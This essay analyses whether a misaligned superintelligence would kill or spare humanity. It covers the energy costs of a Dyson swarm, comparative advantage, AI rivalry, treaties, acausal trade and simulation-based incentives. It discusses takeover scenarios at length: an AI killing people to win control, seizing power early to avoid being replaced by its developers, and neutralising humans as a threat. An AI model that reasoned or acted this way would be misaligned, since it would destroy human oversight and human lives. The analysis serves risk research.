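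Suppose an AI would give up at most one trillionth of its reachable resources to keep people alive. It would not wait a month to protect Earth's climate, because the delay would lose it 17 times that amount. It might build shelters if it could do so in under two days. Otherwise it would scan people's brains and keep the copies. Whether that counts as survival depends partly on each person's attitude to being copied. Redwood Research counts it as death if the person would object on reflection, but not if the person agrees to it.

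Keeping people alive would also take attention. Redwood Research notes that people and organisations are very bad at carrying out tiny priorities unrelated to their main business, even when doing so would take almost no resources. It thinks AIs in the middle of a huge industrial expansion might be better able to do this, but it takes seriously the possibility that an AI would slightly prefer people to live and never get around to saving them.

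### Why an indifferent AI would not pay

All these prices are above zero, and an indifferent AI would gain nothing by paying even the smallest of them.

Yudkowsky makes this point with a comparison to Bernard Arnault, who would not give a stranger $77. Arnault could easily afford it, but that explains very little about whether he would do it. He could spend $77 on an expensive cookie "if he wanted to", and Yudkowsky says the outcome depends almost entirely on whether he wants to. Even if Arnault spent $77 at a time on things chosen at random, he would run out of money after about two billion of them. There are far more than two billion things he could choose from, so he would almost certainly spend nothing on any particular one.

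Arnault is a poor model of how an AI with some humanlike values might behave, because people would be asking the AI not to take sunlight they already have, rather than asking it for a gift. Most humans feel the difference between refusing to give a stranger $77 and stealing $77 from one. An AI that felt it too would care at least a little about what belongs to others, and so would not be indifferent. The difference therefore gives no reason to expect an AI with no humanlike values to leave people their sunlight.

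Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that an AI able to get what it needs from asteroids or the Sun could still have a reason to take Earth's resources. It could take the biosphere as well as the Sun, provided the biosphere yields more energy than collecting it uses. Even if the AI took only the Sun, people would die when Earth froze.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares estimated that living matter holds about ten times the energy that land receives from a day's sunlight, or roughly 2 × 10²² joules. This would add almost nothing to the supply of a finished Dyson swarm, since the Sun gives off as much in about 50 microseconds. It would matter much more early in the expansion. It equals more than 30 years of human energy use at today's rate, and an industry that started at that rate and doubled every two weeks would take about four months to use that much. Christiano calls the gain from burning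 the biosphere a rounding error compared with what would be lost by delay. He is probably right about an AI that weighs its whole future, but even a gain that small would be enough for an AI that had no reason to leave the biosphere alone.

Yudkowsky's conclusion sounds broader than his aim, which he says is only to refute the effective accelerationists' argument that the solar system's size is enough to keep people safe. He does refute it. An AI that always wants slightly more energy will take Earth's share too, unless something in its goals or situation gives it a reason not to. The same reply applies to a galaxy, or to any finite amount of energy.

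The refutation fails for an AI that stops seeking more energy. Wright's calculations suggest that an AI short of material might stop once its swarm caught a tenth of the Sun's light. It could then place the collectors out of Earth's way while giving up very little. Even if it ignored Earth when placing them, the sunlight reaching Earth would fall by only about a tenth. The AI would not kill people by blocking out the Sun, but it might still kill them with industrial heat or by covering the land.

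The argument also leaves open whether a misaligned AI would be indifferent. It might care very slightly about people, or expect other civilisations to reward it for sparing people. Yudkowsky and Soares both say that this is a separate question, which they answer elsewhere.

If an AI cared about people even slightly, the size of the solar system would matter, because a larger energy supply lowers the amount of care needed to keep them alive. This answers Yudkowsky's question of why anyone who could make an AI care about people would need the solar system to be large, when 800 gigawatts would be enough. For an AI confined to Earth, feeding people under lamps would take about a thousandth of the sunlight that the planet absorbs. With the Sun's whole output, it would take less than a trillionth, so a nearly indifferent AI might do it. A completely indifferent AI would still have no reason to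 spare anyone.

### Could people buy their sunlight?

Even if an AI didn't care about people, they might survive by selling it something. This hope usually rests on David Ricardo's law of comparative advantage, which holds that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything.

Suppose an AI's robot can make 1,000 parts or carry out 100 inspections in an hour, while a person can make one part or carry out one inspection. The robot is much better at both jobs, but it makes ten fewer parts for each inspection it does. If the AI gives the person five parts to do an inspection instead, both gain from the trade. The AI ends up with five more parts than if the robot had done the inspection, and the person gets five parts for an hour's work instead of one.

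The person in this example could earn very little. The AI would never give more than ten parts for an inspection, because it could do the inspection itself in the 36 seconds its robot takes to make ten parts. If the robot runs on 1,000 watts, it uses ten watt-hours in that time, so an hour of human work could be worth at most ten watt-hours. A human body uses 100 watt-hours in an hour, and growing the food to supply that energy under lamps takes about 12,500. The person would starve on these earnings, even though they gain from every trade.

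The numbers are invented, but the gap they illustrate could be real. *On comparative advantage and AGI* says, "Comparative advantage alone doesn't mean you get to eat". The theory shows who should do which job to produce as much as possible, but it doesn't guarantee anyone a living wage.

Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, explains how this might happen in an ordinary market economy. He considers AI that can replace human workers in every task, and starts from a standard formula for total output,

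*Y* = *A* *L*ᵃ *K*ᵇ *W*ᶜ.

Here *L* is labour, including the work that AIs do, *K* is equipment and buildings, and *W* is land or anything else that investment can't increase. *A* is the level of technology. The exponents are positive and add up to 1, so doubling all three inputs would double output. In a competitive market, a worker's wage equals the output that one more worker adds. If *L* and *K* both grow *n* times while *W* stays fixed, the formula implies that wages change by a factor of *n*⁻ᶜ. With *c* at 0.1, a thousandfold expansion cuts wages in half, and a ten-billionfold expansion cuts them to a tenth of their original level.

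Better technology has made up for this since the Industrial Revolution, and Barnett thinks it might keep doing so for many years after such AI arrives. But technology can't improve forever. Productivity growth of 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply output by about 10¹²⁹, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once progress slows, it can no longer make up for scarcity. In a human economy, wages can't stay below the cost of food, because there would soon be fewer workers. With AIs doing the work, wages could fall as low as the cost of running an AI, which may be much less than the cost of feeding a person.

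Barnett guesses there is a one in three chance of wages falling below subsistence within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100. He says he isn't predicting starvation, because people could live on dividends, welfare payments or charity. All three depend on someone respecting people's property or caring about their welfare. An indifferent AI that took over would do neither, leaving people with only their wages.

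Energy is the scarce input most relevant to a Dyson swarm. According to *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, the economics writer Noah Smith is optimistic about human jobs except in a world where people compete with AIs for energy or another scarce resource. The post adds that the remaining jobs might change faster than people could learn them. Solar energy as a whole would not be scarce until the swarm was nearly complete. If the AI used ground-based solar power, however, land on Earth would run short much earlier, after seven or eight doublings.

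### Trade or theft

Comparative advantage compares trading with not trading. It leaves out a third option, in which the stronger party takes what the weaker one has. Yudkowsky asks whether people could use a given amount of sunlight to produce more of what superintelligences value than the superintelligences could produce from it themselves. He thinks it would be odd if people could. He also mentions the European settlement of the Americas, where the existing inhabitants' labour was not necessarily worth more to the settlers than the inhabitants' land. *Comparative advantage and AI* includes the objection that settlers bought large tracts of that land, and replies that this trade was very minor compared with the theft.

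*Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* gives an extreme example in which a person makes 100 cat videos a day and an AI could use the same resources to make vastly more. If the world were going to last only one day, the AI would try to seize the resources even with a one in 50,000 chance of success, provided it could make more than five million videos with them and would lose only the person's 100 by failing. The longer the future, the worse the odds it would accept. People who are already protected from theft could expect an AI to trade with them, but the prospect of trade would not itself protect them.

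Working horses are the usual illustration. The Marginal Revolution post *Does the theory of comparative advantage apply to horses?* (2012) asked where the model fails for them. Horses must still have had a comparative advantage in something when tractors arrived, but their owners could do better by spending the money for hay on fuel, and many sold their draft horses for meat.

Unlike horses, people in a normal economy can learn new trades, own shares in the machines that replace them, and vote for governments that tax the proceeds. Machines can also make human workers more productive. A toy model in *Learning more from horse employment history* shows that wages can stay above subsistence forever if technology that helps people improves quickly enough compared with technology that replaces them. If the first improves by 1% or 2% a year and the second by more than 10%, human labour eventually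 becomes obsolete. After a takeover, people could still learn new trades, but their shares and votes would be worthless unless the AI chose to honour them.

*AGI will not make labor worthless* argues that human labor will keep some value. A commenter replied that this optimism depends on doubts about how capable and cheap AIs will become, and not on comparative advantage. That seems right. People can compete only while machines that do the same work cost more to build and run, which probably wouldn't last long once a superintelligence was designing the machines.

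### Ants

People who think trade with a superintelligence is hopeless often point out that humans don't trade with ants. Grace (2023) thinks they misunderstand why, because ants could do many useful jobs, such as cleaning the insides of pipes, looking for leaks behind walls or chasing other insects off crops. She estimates that a colony of a million ants eats about 2 kilograms of food a day and might work for $5. In that time it could clear about 50 grams of crumbs from the floor of a small cafeteria, while a human cleaner costs around $35 an hour.

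She thinks humans don't hire ants because humans can't tell ants what to do or promise to pay them. An AI could talk to people, so the comparison fails. Even very simple deals can be worth making. If people could tell ants to leave the kitchen or be poisoned, both sides would benefit. *Comparative advantage and AI* imagines a similar bargain with mosquitoes, in which people supply stored blood and the mosquitoes never bite anyone again.

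Grace is right that great power on one side doesn't make the other side useless. Yet humans can communicate quite well with dogs and horses, and still mostly own them and breed them to be more obedient. Soares expects that an AI able to rearrange a person's atoms into a better trading partner, or into a machine it didn't have to pay, would do that instead of trading with the person. He thinks one big reason humans have kept cows is that nobody yet knows how to turn the same material into something more useful.

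Grace accepts that people may one day be less useful to AIs than ants could be to humans, because ants can still do things that humans can't. She doubts this would happen as soon as AIs became very powerful, and expects people to remain useful for some niche tasks for a while.

People would have the most bargaining power in the first stage of the industrial explosion, when AIs do the planning but still need human physical labor. An AI would then have good reason to keep its workers fed, but each new robot would make their labor less valuable. People might have several years to negotiate a deal if industry doubled every year, or a few months if it doubled every two weeks. After that, they would depend on the AI to keep its side of the deal even though it no longer needed them.

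## When would an AI have reason to kill people or take what they live on?

An indifferent AI would kill people as a by-product of using the land, air and sunlight they need. An AI might also kill them because it feared them, because it was fighting them for control, or because a rival would overtake it if it slowed down to protect them. These reasons could outweigh an AI's slight preference for people to live.

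Christiano adds reasons that depend on an AI's particular values. It might want to turn Earth into a giant data centre, or it might dislike people. Nobody knows how common such values would be. Fear, fighting and rivalry depend more on the AI's situation, so they are easier to analyse.

### People as a threat

Soares argues that people who have just built one superintelligence could build another. People alone might stand no chance against the first, but the second could be a serious rival. To let people live, the first AI would have to secure all its infrastructure against whatever they built next, or monitor them closely enough to stop them, even as they tried to defeat the monitoring. He thinks taking people apart for materials would be easier.

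The researcher Carl Shulman replied in the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?* that the AI could assign several superintelligent guards to each person. He thinks the guards would use little energy compared with a human body, and far less than a trillionth of the AI's resources. They could also run people's homes and equipment.

His comparison with the human body holds if the guards are very efficient. Five guards running on 20 watts each, like a human brain, would use as much power as one body. If guarding a person instead took ten chips like Nvidia's B200, guarding eight billion people would take 8 × 10¹³ watts. That is about one five-trillionth of the Sun's output, but four times as much energy as people use today. An AI could easily spare that much once it had a star, but not when it had just seized Earth's existing industry.

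The guards might also fail. Christiano thinks that even a moderately advanced civilisation could use much less than a trillionth of its resources and have far less than a one in a billion chance of being "seriously inconvenienced by humanity". The importance of a one in a billion chance depends on how much the AI would lose. If it would lose a thousandth of its resources, the expected loss is a trillionth of them. If it would lose everything, the expected loss is a billionth, and an AI willing to give up only a trillionth to keep people alive would kill them. So the guards have to be extremely reliable and use few resources.

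An AI could probably stop people from building a rival without killing them. People would need advanced chips and electricity to build one, and an AI that ran all the factories could refuse to supply either. A rival might eventually run on hardware small enough to hide, but it would start far behind. If industry doubled every two weeks, a rival that started a year late would face an AI nearly 70 million times its size. If industry doubled once a year, the first AI would be only twice as large, and people would remain a threat for much longer.

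Shulman's reply doesn't help people under an indifferent AI, which would have no reason to spend resources on guards. It matters for an AI that would slightly prefer to keep people alive, because fear of them needn't override that preference once the AI is powerful.

### A weak AI also needs people

People threaten a weak AI much more than a very powerful one. They could switch off its data centres, retrain it or send soldiers, and it couldn't watch everyone. Christiano thinks it especially plausible that a weak AI would kill most people to win a conflict, but considers this motive negligible for a very powerful AI.

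But a weak AI would still need human labour, as in the first stage of the industrial explosion. If it killed the workers who run power stations and replace broken chips before it had enough robots to do their jobs, it would soon lose its electricity. This need wouldn't protect everyone, because the AI might keep alive only the people it found useful.

The protection might not last long either. Binder expects robot production to rise from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years of AI matching human cognitive work. If each robot replaced four people, as he assumes elsewhere, ten million robots would do the work of 40 million people, about 1% of the world's workforce. That might be enough to run the power stations, data centres and robot factories an AI needed for itself.

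An AI that feared people would be most dangerous to them after it stopped needing them but before it was secure against them. Fast industrial growth would shorten this period, since the AI would soon have enough power to guard everyone.

### Deaths during a takeover

A takeover could kill many people before the AI had built anything in space. Christiano suggests that a weak AI might threaten people to make them back down and then carry out the threats, or might kill people because it had no other way to be sure they would stop resisting.

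An AI that would keep people alive after a takeover might still kill them during one. Suppose an AI values human survival at a thousandth of everything it stands to gain. If it faced no opposition, it would keep people alive, because doing so would use up only a tiny part of that gain. Now suppose that fighting without mass killing lowers its chance of winning from 60% to 55%. It would spare people only if it valued their survival at 9% or more of what it stood to gain, so it would kill them.

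An AI might also attempt a takeover before it was likely to succeed. If it expected its developers to replace it next year, it might prefer even a 10% chance of success now to waiting. A failed attempt could still kill a great many people. One commenter on Soares's post thinks that if an all-powerful AI appears, a weaker one may well have tried and failed to wipe out humanity first. Such a failure would at least warn the survivors, but an AI that could judge its chances well might wait until it was likely to succeed, so a warning isn't guaranteed.

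An AI much stronger than human defences could probably take over with less killing, because people would have little time or ability to resist. The deadliest takeover might therefore come from an AI only slightly stronger than those defences, whether or not it sought the Sun's energy.

### When a month's delay is expensive

A civilisation that delayed its expansion for a month to protect Earth would lose about one part in 60 billion of the resources it could ever reach. But a competitor that waited while others kept expanding could lose most of its share.

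Suppose two AIs have equal amounts of industry, and each will end up with a share of the Sun's light in proportion to its industry. One stops growing for a while to keep Earth livable, and the other doesn't. If the delay is *D* and the doubling time is *T*, the AI that waited gets a share of

1 / (1 + 2^(*D*/*T*)).

| Delay | Its share if industry doubles every two weeks | Its share if industry doubles every year | Share of reachable resources lost if both wait |
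|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 47.5% | 49.9% | 10⁻¹² |
| 1 month | 18% | 48.6% | 1.7 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| 1 year | 1 in 70 million | 33% | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

Suppose two AIs are competing for the Sun's energy, their industry doubles every two weeks, and both would slightly prefer people to live. If both wait a month, each still gets half the energy and people survive. If only one waits, its share falls to 18% and the other's factories overheat Earth anyway. The other AI raises its share from 50% to 82% by carrying on.

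If AIs compete for the Sun's energy, and each one's share of the Sun becomes its share of everything beyond, an AI would refrain from killing people or taking what they live on only if it valued human survival at least as much as 32% of all available resources. An AI without rivals would need to value human survival at only one part in 60 billion of those resources. Rivalry therefore makes the necessary preference almost 20 billion times stronger.

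Rivalry is less likely to rule out ways of keeping people alive that take fewer resources. After eight doublings, an AI with half of all industry could grow food for everyone under lamps with 4% of its power. The power needed for this wouldn't increase as its industry grew, so the AI would be set back by about 20 hours and end up with 49% of the Sun instead of 50%. That is still a large loss for an AI with a very weak preference for keeping people alive, but people in shelters would have a much better chance of surviving than people who needed the whole planet.

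A gap in the swarm would also be hard to keep open, because another AI could catch any light let through to Earth. A hole at Mercury's distance from the Sun that was big enough to give Earth normal daylight would let out nearly 300 million times as much power as people use today. The AI that left the hole would have to stop smaller rivals from filling it.

Christiano thinks that if humanity dies after an AI takeover, the most likely reason is conflict between powerful AIs. He thinks death from an AI's indifference is possible but less likely than death from such conflict, from violence during a takeover, or from an AI's particular values. Soares replied that he doesn't expect drawn-out fights over resources, because he thinks a single AI could gain a decisive advantage more easily than Christiano believes.

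### Would one competitor win quickly?

With a constant doubling time, a competitor twice as large as its rival stays twice as large. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) considers economies that grow faster as they get bigger, following

*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*),

where *Y*₀ is output at the start, *t* is time and *k* sets how much size speeds up growth. Suppose two economies start with 60 and 40 units of output, and *k* is 1/600. After nine years they have 600 and 100 units, so the leader's share has risen from 60% to 86%. The formula gives infinite output after ten years, so it can describe only part of the expansion.

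A country would need more than half of world output to win by outgrowing the rest of the world, since otherwise the others could trade among themselves and outgrow it. It would also have to stop them from copying its technology. Forethought thinks this would take a huge effort, because companies compete to sell abroad and most of the world's factories are in other countries. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* replies that leaks and spying would drop sharply once AIs did all the sensitive work and no human knew the secrets.

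If that is right, a leading AI could pull away from its rivals more easily than a country can today. Once it was safely ahead, it could slow down, so Soares's quick winner would be better for people than a long contest, provided the winner wanted them alive. But even a short contest could be deadly. Ten doublings at two weeks each would take less than five months and bring industry on Earth to the point where the planet could no longer get rid of the heat.

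### Burning the commons

Competition can also reward haste even when nobody intends it to. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson 1998) models colonists who spread from star to star when nobody can enforce property rights and whoever arrives first keeps the star. In the model, if the colonists vary enough and the process lasts long enough, the only ones left at the front are those who travel at the fastest speed they can sustain.

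Suppose two groups of colonists each take 100 years to settle one star and reach the next, but one group spends an extra year at each star protecting whatever lives there. After a thousand stars, that group is a thousand years behind, and the other has already taken everything ahead of it. Only the less careful colonists remain at the front, even though no individual has become more ruthless.

Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. He suggests that such colonists might skip slow projects like enclosing a star, because the benefits would take too long to arrive. That would spare the Sun but not necessarily Earth, which has material and energy that are quick to use. And if collectors could double every few weeks or months, building a swarm would no longer be slow.

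The model predicts little about the first AIs to leave Earth, because selection needs many generations to work. *Space races* contrasts Hanson's short hops with long-range settlement, which has few generations and uses limited resources, so internal competition might lead to different strategies. The model is more useful as a warning about expanding without rules. In *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson (2008) argued that the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era. They would have to coordinate early. In a 1998 mailing-list message, Hanson estimated that the resources needed to catch colonists who had slipped ahead would rise roughly exponentially with their lead.

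Binder finds restraint unstable on Earth for a similar reason. *The AI Industrial Explosion* compares two equally sized countries that could each grow at a rate of 0.8 a year. One reinvests everything and the other reinvests half. After two years the first produces about twice as much as the second, and at the same rates it would produce about 55 times as much after ten. Since factories can make weapons, Binder thinks the slower country would risk its security as well as its wealth. Rival AIs would have the same reason not to set aside a fixed share of their output for people.

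### Could rival AIs agree to limits?

Both AIs in the two-party example would rather wait together than race. If they could make a binding agreement, the loss from protecting Earth for a month would fall back to one part in 60 billion. Only one of them would need to care about people, because it could make up for the other's loss by handing over one part in 60 billion of its own half.

AIs might be better than people at making such agreements. They might let each other inspect their software, or jointly build a new AI to enforce the terms and give it control of the relevant factories. They could also watch for cheating by measuring the waste heat from factories. An AI could direct some of that heat away from its rival's sensors, but it would struggle to hide a large industry on Earth.

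However, the inspectors would have to catch cheating quickly. With two-week doublings, an AI that cheated for two days would raise its share to 52.5%, and one that cheated for a month would raise it to 82%. With yearly doublings, a month of cheating would raise its share by less than two percentage points.

Commenters on *But why would the AI kill us?* disagreed about whether AIs would coordinate with each other. One argued that AIs could trade with each other unless their goals were directly opposed, and might agree to split the universe and leave humanity out of the negotiations. Another replied that coordination is hard for everyone, and that nobody has shown why AIs would do it better than people.

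Nobody knows whether one superintelligence could trust its inspection of another's software, so the second commenter's doubt is reasonable. But the first commenter's point would hold even if the AIs could trust each other. European colonial powers sometimes settled their disputes by dividing up other people's land. Peace between AIs would remove the reason to hurry, but people would be safe only if at least one AI asked for the settlement to include them.

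### If people direct the expansion

Governments and companies with obedient AIs could also race each other. Each would keep the output of its own factories, but the heat from them would affect everyone. Their leaders and their leaders' families live on Earth, so the leaders would have a much stronger reason than a misaligned AI to stop in time, but each would still want the others to stop first.

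Nobody has settled who would own the energy. Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which the United States, Russia and China have all joined, no country may appropriate outer space or anything in it by any means, including claiming sovereignty, use or occupation. All countries are free to explore and use it, keep ownership of the objects they launch, and are responsible for what their companies do there. Whoever launched a collector would therefore own it, but the treaty has no rule about the sunlight it catches.

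Since 2015, American law has let citizens own the material they mine from asteroids, and a few other countries have similar laws. A company could argue that it likewise owns the energy it collects. That seems reasonable for one collector. But a swarm that caught all the Sun's light would leave none for anyone else, so other countries could argue that its owner had taken possession of the Sun by using it. No court has had to decide such a case.

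A large enough lead might matter more than the law. Forethought points out that even if countries divided the solar system in proportion to their economies, a temporary lead on Earth would become a permanent lead in resources. It leaves open whether a country with 60% of world output could take more than 90% of the solar system. Collectors near the Sun would shade those further out, which might help whoever had the most heat-resistant design.

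A country that got into space first might also try to keep others on the ground. Forethought's *Space Debris and Launch Denial* considers an actor that fills the orbits around Earth with debris to make launches prohibitively difficult. *Could space debris block access to outer space* considers it unlikely that debris would trap civilisation on Earth for any meaningful time, but suggests that a leader could use it to make catching up more expensive.

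Most people might get little from the expansion even if other people controlled it. Binder notes that governments have always needed citizens as taxpayers and soldiers, but that rulers with enough oil money can already ignore their people. Full automation could let every government do the same. One response is to guarantee everyone an income. In the podcast *Buying Into the Singularity*, members of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, discuss a plan that would delay superintelligence until 2040 and pay each citizen a dividend of $1 million a year, rising to $10 million.

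A limit on industrial heat would leave a lot of room for growth. If countries agreed to cap the warming from that heat at 0.7 kelvin before feedbacks, they could use 150 kilowatts for each person alive today, about 60 times the present average. They could check compliance by satellite, because factories on that scale would be easy to see in infrared.

Countries have agreed to comparable limits before. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests in space, in the atmosphere and under water. Since 1987 nearly every country has joined the Montreal Protocol, which phased out most of the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. But the countries that signed these agreements gave up fairly little. They have done much worse at limiting carbon dioxide, which requires giving up more, and under a heat limit they would have to give up growth while their rivals might be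 cheating.

Existing law does little to protect Earth's sunlight. A 1977 convention bans hostile uses of environmental modification, so it might cover a swarm built to darken an enemy's country, but not one that darkened Earth as a side effect. The Outer Space Treaty makes countries liable for damage their space objects cause on Earth, but nobody has tested whether a shadow would count as damage.

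A new treaty could require every collector to turn edge-on whenever it passed between Earth and the Sun. The owners would lose very little power, and anyone on Earth could see whether they had complied. Enforcing the treaty would be harder. A country can leave the Outer Space Treaty by giving one year's notice. If a new treaty had the same rule, a country whose industry in space doubled every two weeks could make it nearly 70 million times larger before the withdrawal took effect.

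## What could lead an AI to spare people, and how likely is that?

A misaligned AI might spare people because training left it caring slightly about them, because somebody else would give it something in return, or because it suspected someone was testing it. Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote Redwood Research's notes on deaths after an AI takeover, puts the chance of at least a slight motive at about 85%. One commenter on the notes couldn't go above 10% to 15%. This difference explains much of the disagreement about whether people would survive.

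### A little concern left over from training

Christiano expects the preferences of advanced AIs to be messy, as human preferences are. He points out in the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?* that most human societies would spend far more than a trillionth of their resources on all sorts of things, such as helping aliens, treating fictional characters well and respecting gods who probably don't exist. A mind with such messy preferences has many chances to care a little about the civilisation that made it. He could imagine an argument lowering his estimate of the chance of such concern to 50%, but not to 10%.

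In a separate exchange with Soares, he added that humans are the only known very intelligent species, and that they give well over a millionth of their resources to weaker creatures. This generosity evolved without anyone intending it. Generosity on this scale takes so few resources that evolution barely selects against it, and he thinks training barely selects against it either. AIs also learn by imitating people, and developers reward them for acting kindly.

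Soares thinks that making an AI care even a tiny bit about people is "almost as hard as the entire alignment problem". He means care that would last after the AI had become vastly more capable and had thought its values through. An AI might start out with a preference involving humans, but once it could rearrange matter however it liked, something other than actual humans might satisfy that preference best.

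*Niceness is unnatural* argues that human kindness depends on social conditions. People are good at spotting those who only pretend to care, and the pretenders do worse, so people benefit from actually caring. Training might not favor real concern in an AI, because developers who can't tell it from a good imitation will reward both equally.

Yudkowsky has listed about ten such accidents of human history that made people kind. Christiano replies that a long list of independent causes makes kindness look less rare, since another sort of mind would probably have a few causes of its own. That's a fair point, though nobody can estimate a probability from a single example. Christiano does accept that evolution shaped human kindness before people were very clever, while developers keep training AIs as they get smarter. If an AI were trained for long enough in situations where kindness was a serious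 handicap, it would eventually stop being kind.

Even an AI that cared about people might not preserve them as they are. Soares considers it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something like humans, but he expects it to build an improved imitation, which he doesn't count as survival. He compares this to people preserving a wilderness but ending the suffering of its wild animals, which might leave it not much like the original.

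Christiano answers that ordinary kindness includes checking with whoever you are trying to help, and trying something else if they think your help is as bad as murder. Soares doubts that an AI's concern would include that check. For example, an AI might grant people's wishes, and only the most careful people would wish for things that left them alive and well.

### How much is a slight preference worth?

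An AI could prefer that people live and still kill them all, if it valued other uses of the same resources more. A commenter on Greenblatt's notes compares this to buying fruit. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of the fruit budget on apples.

The reader who gave 10% to 15% illustrates the problem with an AI that loses one point for each human it kills and gains 1,000 points for each star it can use. Killing eight billion people would be as bad for this AI as losing eight million stars, so it would give up the solar system to avoid killing them. But three galaxies, or roughly 300 billion stars, move out of reach every year, so the AI would wait at most 14 minutes to save everyone on Earth.

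In his replies to Redwood Research's commenters, Greenblatt describes a different sort of caring, in which an AI would set aside a billionth or a trillionth of its resources for people even after finding out how much it had. He agrees that an AI interested only in the final arrangement of matter wouldn't do this. But people often aren't like that, and he says even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy.

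His critics think this is a human quirk that a superintelligence is unlikely to share. Nobody has evidence either way. But the distinction matters a lot for his 85%, because an AI counts towards it only if it both wishes people well and is willing to give up whole galaxies' worth of stars, if that is what a billionth comes to.

### Payment by aliens

An AI that spread through space might eventually meet aliens, and some of them might pay for living humans. An open letter to future AIs by Chakrabarti (2025), intended to end up in their training data, gives related reasons for restraint. By sparing people, an AI would keep its options open in case it later found a use for them. It would also show any aliens it met that it could be trusted with weaker neighbours. It might also set an example for AIs that it had created and sent too far away to control.

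An AI that spared people in order to trade them to aliens would have a long wait. David Matolcsi (2024) argues in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* that the nearest expanding aliens are probably at least 100 million light years away, since otherwise such aliens would be common enough to have taken Earth already. Even if the AI and the aliens both expanded at nearly the speed of light, they wouldn't meet for 50 million years. The AI might also never meet anyone who wants living humans. If protecting Earth for a month loses the AI a quarter of a galaxy, and it sees a 1% chance of ever finding such a buyer, the buyer would have to offer at least 25 galaxies for the trade to be worthwhile.

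Stored brain scans would be easier to keep than living people and might sell better. Soares finds it plausible that an AI would save people's brain-states and sell them to aliens. One of Greenblatt's commenters points out that a scan would suit almost any customer, including those who wanted an untouched specimen. Greenblatt replies that it would be surprising if the highest bidder wanted something that people regard as close to death. He also thinks that keeping people's bodies alive would delay an AI only slightly more than scanning them, because it would have to round everyone up either way.

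The more sceptical reader sees a 5% to 10% chance that trade with aliens, of any kind, would lead an AI to spare people. Enough aliens would have to care about the loss of humans in particular, and not accept a trillion other happy beings as compensation.

### Trade without contact

Acausal trade is cooperation between agents that cannot communicate, each acting on its prediction of what the other would do. Imagine two copies of one program in separate rooms. Each can press a button to take $1 from its own account and put $10 in the other's. Neither can see what the other does, but each knows that they run the same code, so each can predict that the other will make the same choice. If both press, each gains $9.

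The agents don't have to be identical, as long as each can predict the other well enough to know that the other's cooperation depends on its own.

The hope that a misaligned AI would spare people usually involves the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which the universe keeps splitting into branches that can't contact each other. In some branches people build an AI that does what they intended, while in others a misaligned AI takes over. People in the successful branches could work out what the misaligned AIs want and make some of it, but only for the kinds of AI that spare people. A misaligned AI that predicted this would have a reason to spare the people in its own branch. If the two outcomes were equally common, and the successful branches gave ten planets for every Earth that an AI left alone, the AI would give up one planet in half the branches and gain ten in the other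 half.

Soares had already argued against hopes like this one in *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*. He says it is a mistake to think that agents who reason this way are friendly to each other. They cooperate when they gain by it, so someone has to give them something in return.

Soares doubts that people in the branches where humanity succeeds could offer enough. Someone can give humanity a 20% chance without humanity succeeding in 20% of branches, because the 20% describes their own uncertainty and the outcome may already be nearly settled. In an example of his that Matolcsi quotes, success would take 75 lucky coin flips in a row, so failed branches would outnumber successful ones by about 4 × 10²² to one. Roughly 10²¹ stars are within reach, so even if the survivors handed over everything they had, they could not secure one star for the people in each failed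 branch.

Matolcsi thinks people could easily offer nearly one part in ten million of their resources. Since a month's delay loses an AI only one part in 60 billion, the trade works if at least one branch in 6,000 succeeds, which is about the chance of winning twelve or thirteen coin flips in a row. Matolcsi also argues that the AI should count every civilisation roughly like ours, including branches that split off 200 years ago, not just those in our present situation. That would make it much less likely that too few civilisations succeed for the trade to work.

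Soares also worries that the survivors would rather spend the resources on themselves. Matolcsi replies that plenty of people would give up some of their own share, and promises to do so himself. A commenter compares this to a child vowing to spend all his money on comic books when he grows up. Matolcsi thinks the adult might well keep such a promise if it took only a hundred-millionth of his fortune. But people who make Matolcsi's promise today would have perhaps a million years to change their minds.

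Christiano also mentions a related idea, evidential cooperation in large worlds. In a big enough universe, an agent's own choice is evidence about what similar agents elsewhere will choose, so it may do best to be generous, since it can then expect them to be generous too. Soares says this has seemed like "mumbojumbo" to him whenever he has looked at it closely.

### An AI that might be in a simulation

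Matolcsi thinks the same bargain is easier to follow, and might persuade more kinds of AI, if the successful people run simulations. The idea goes back at least to a 2007 message-board post by Rolf Nelson, and Bostrom later discussed a version of it. Matolcsi's plan has four steps:

1. People who have succeeded, with a superintelligence to help them, simulate many civilisations that are about to build advanced AI. The simulations are good enough to fool an AI that has only just become able to take over.
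2. When a misaligned AI takes over in one of them, the simulators watch what it does.
3. It passes if it prevents other dangerous AIs, leaves people free on Earth for at least a billion years, and alters itself so that it can never go back on this. It has to do so before it becomes clever enough to tell whether it is in a simulation.
4. If it passes, the simulators give it ten planets in the real universe. If it fails, the best it can expect is a server to run on.

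A real AI that has just taken over can't tell whether it is one of the simulated ones. Let *q* be the probability it gives to being simulated. Sparing people gains it ten planets with probability *q* and loses it one with probability 1 − *q*, so it should spare them if 10*q* > 1 − *q*, or when *q* is more than 1/11 (about 9%). This assumes that Earth is all it gives up. The delay would lose it far more than one planet, so Matolcsi says the simulators should raise the reward to match.

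He offers rewards rather than threats because he thinks tormenting a simulated AI would be wrong, and a clever one might refuse to give in to threats anyway.

Soares partly accepts that an AI might be in a simulation, but he sees no particular reason to expect that whoever runs it would reward the AI for being nice to humans. Matolcsi finds this unconvincing, because the descendants of a civilisation like ours have an obvious interest in simulating this moment of history. The AI might still think of so many other possible simulators, wanting so many different things, that it ignored them all.

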